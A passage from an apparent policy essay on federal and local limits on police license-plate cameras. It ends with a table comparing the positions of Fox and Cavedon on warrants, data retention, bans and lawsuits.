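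There is also a good argument for some federal rules that bind the states. A town can't protect its residents from cameras in the next state, and Fung worried that police in Austin could ask a friend in Fort Worth to run a search. In 1994 Congress addressed a similar problem by restricting what states could do with the personal information in their driver records and letting people sue those who knowingly misused it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in Reno v. Condon (2000). Congress may therefore have more room to act than Cavedon suggested when he said it had only a "limited ability" to regulate state and local agencies.

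Luna's ban and the broader version of Massie's plan are harder to defend on these grounds. The ban would overrule towns whose voters want the cameras, and the broader plan would use unrelated grants to pressure them. Cavedon's answer fits Cato's usual principles better because he would let communities make different choices while courts and legislatures protect drivers' rights in all of them.

### Where Fox and Cavedon stood

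The table shows Fox's positions in *The Digital Panopticon*, Cavedon's in his Ash Center interview, and those in the Norfolk brief.

| Limit | Favored | Thought insufficient | No stated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants for historical searches | Cavedon, Ash Center; Cavedon, Bondank-Harmon and Skorup, Norfolk brief | Cavedon, Ash Center, unless judges examine applications more carefully | Fox, *The Digital Panopticon*, on a specific warrant rule |
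| Short retention | Cavedon, Ash Center (30 days) | | Fox, *The Digital Panopticon* |
| Limits on sharing | | Cavedon, Ash Center | Fox, *The Digital Panopticon*, on what the limits should be |
| Ban on federal purchase and access | Fox, *The Digital Panopticon* | | Cavedon, Ash Center, on a complete ban |
| Conditions on federal grants | Fox, *The Digital Panopticon*; Cavedon, Ash Center, as one option | | |
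| Outright national ban | Fox, *The Digital Panopticon*, by listing Luna's plan with approval | | Cavedon, Ash Center, who preferred local choice |
| Ending city contracts | Fox, *The Digital Panopticon* | | Cavedon, Ash Center, who left it to communities |
| Flock's own rules | | Fox, *The Digital Panopticon*; Cavedon, Ash Center | |
| Damages suits against vendors | Fox, *The Digital Panopticon* | | Cavedon, Ash Center |
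| Easier suits against police | Fox, *The Digital Panopticon*; Cavedon, Ash Center | | |
| Hawley's bill | | | Fox and Cavedon, whose August pieces came before it |
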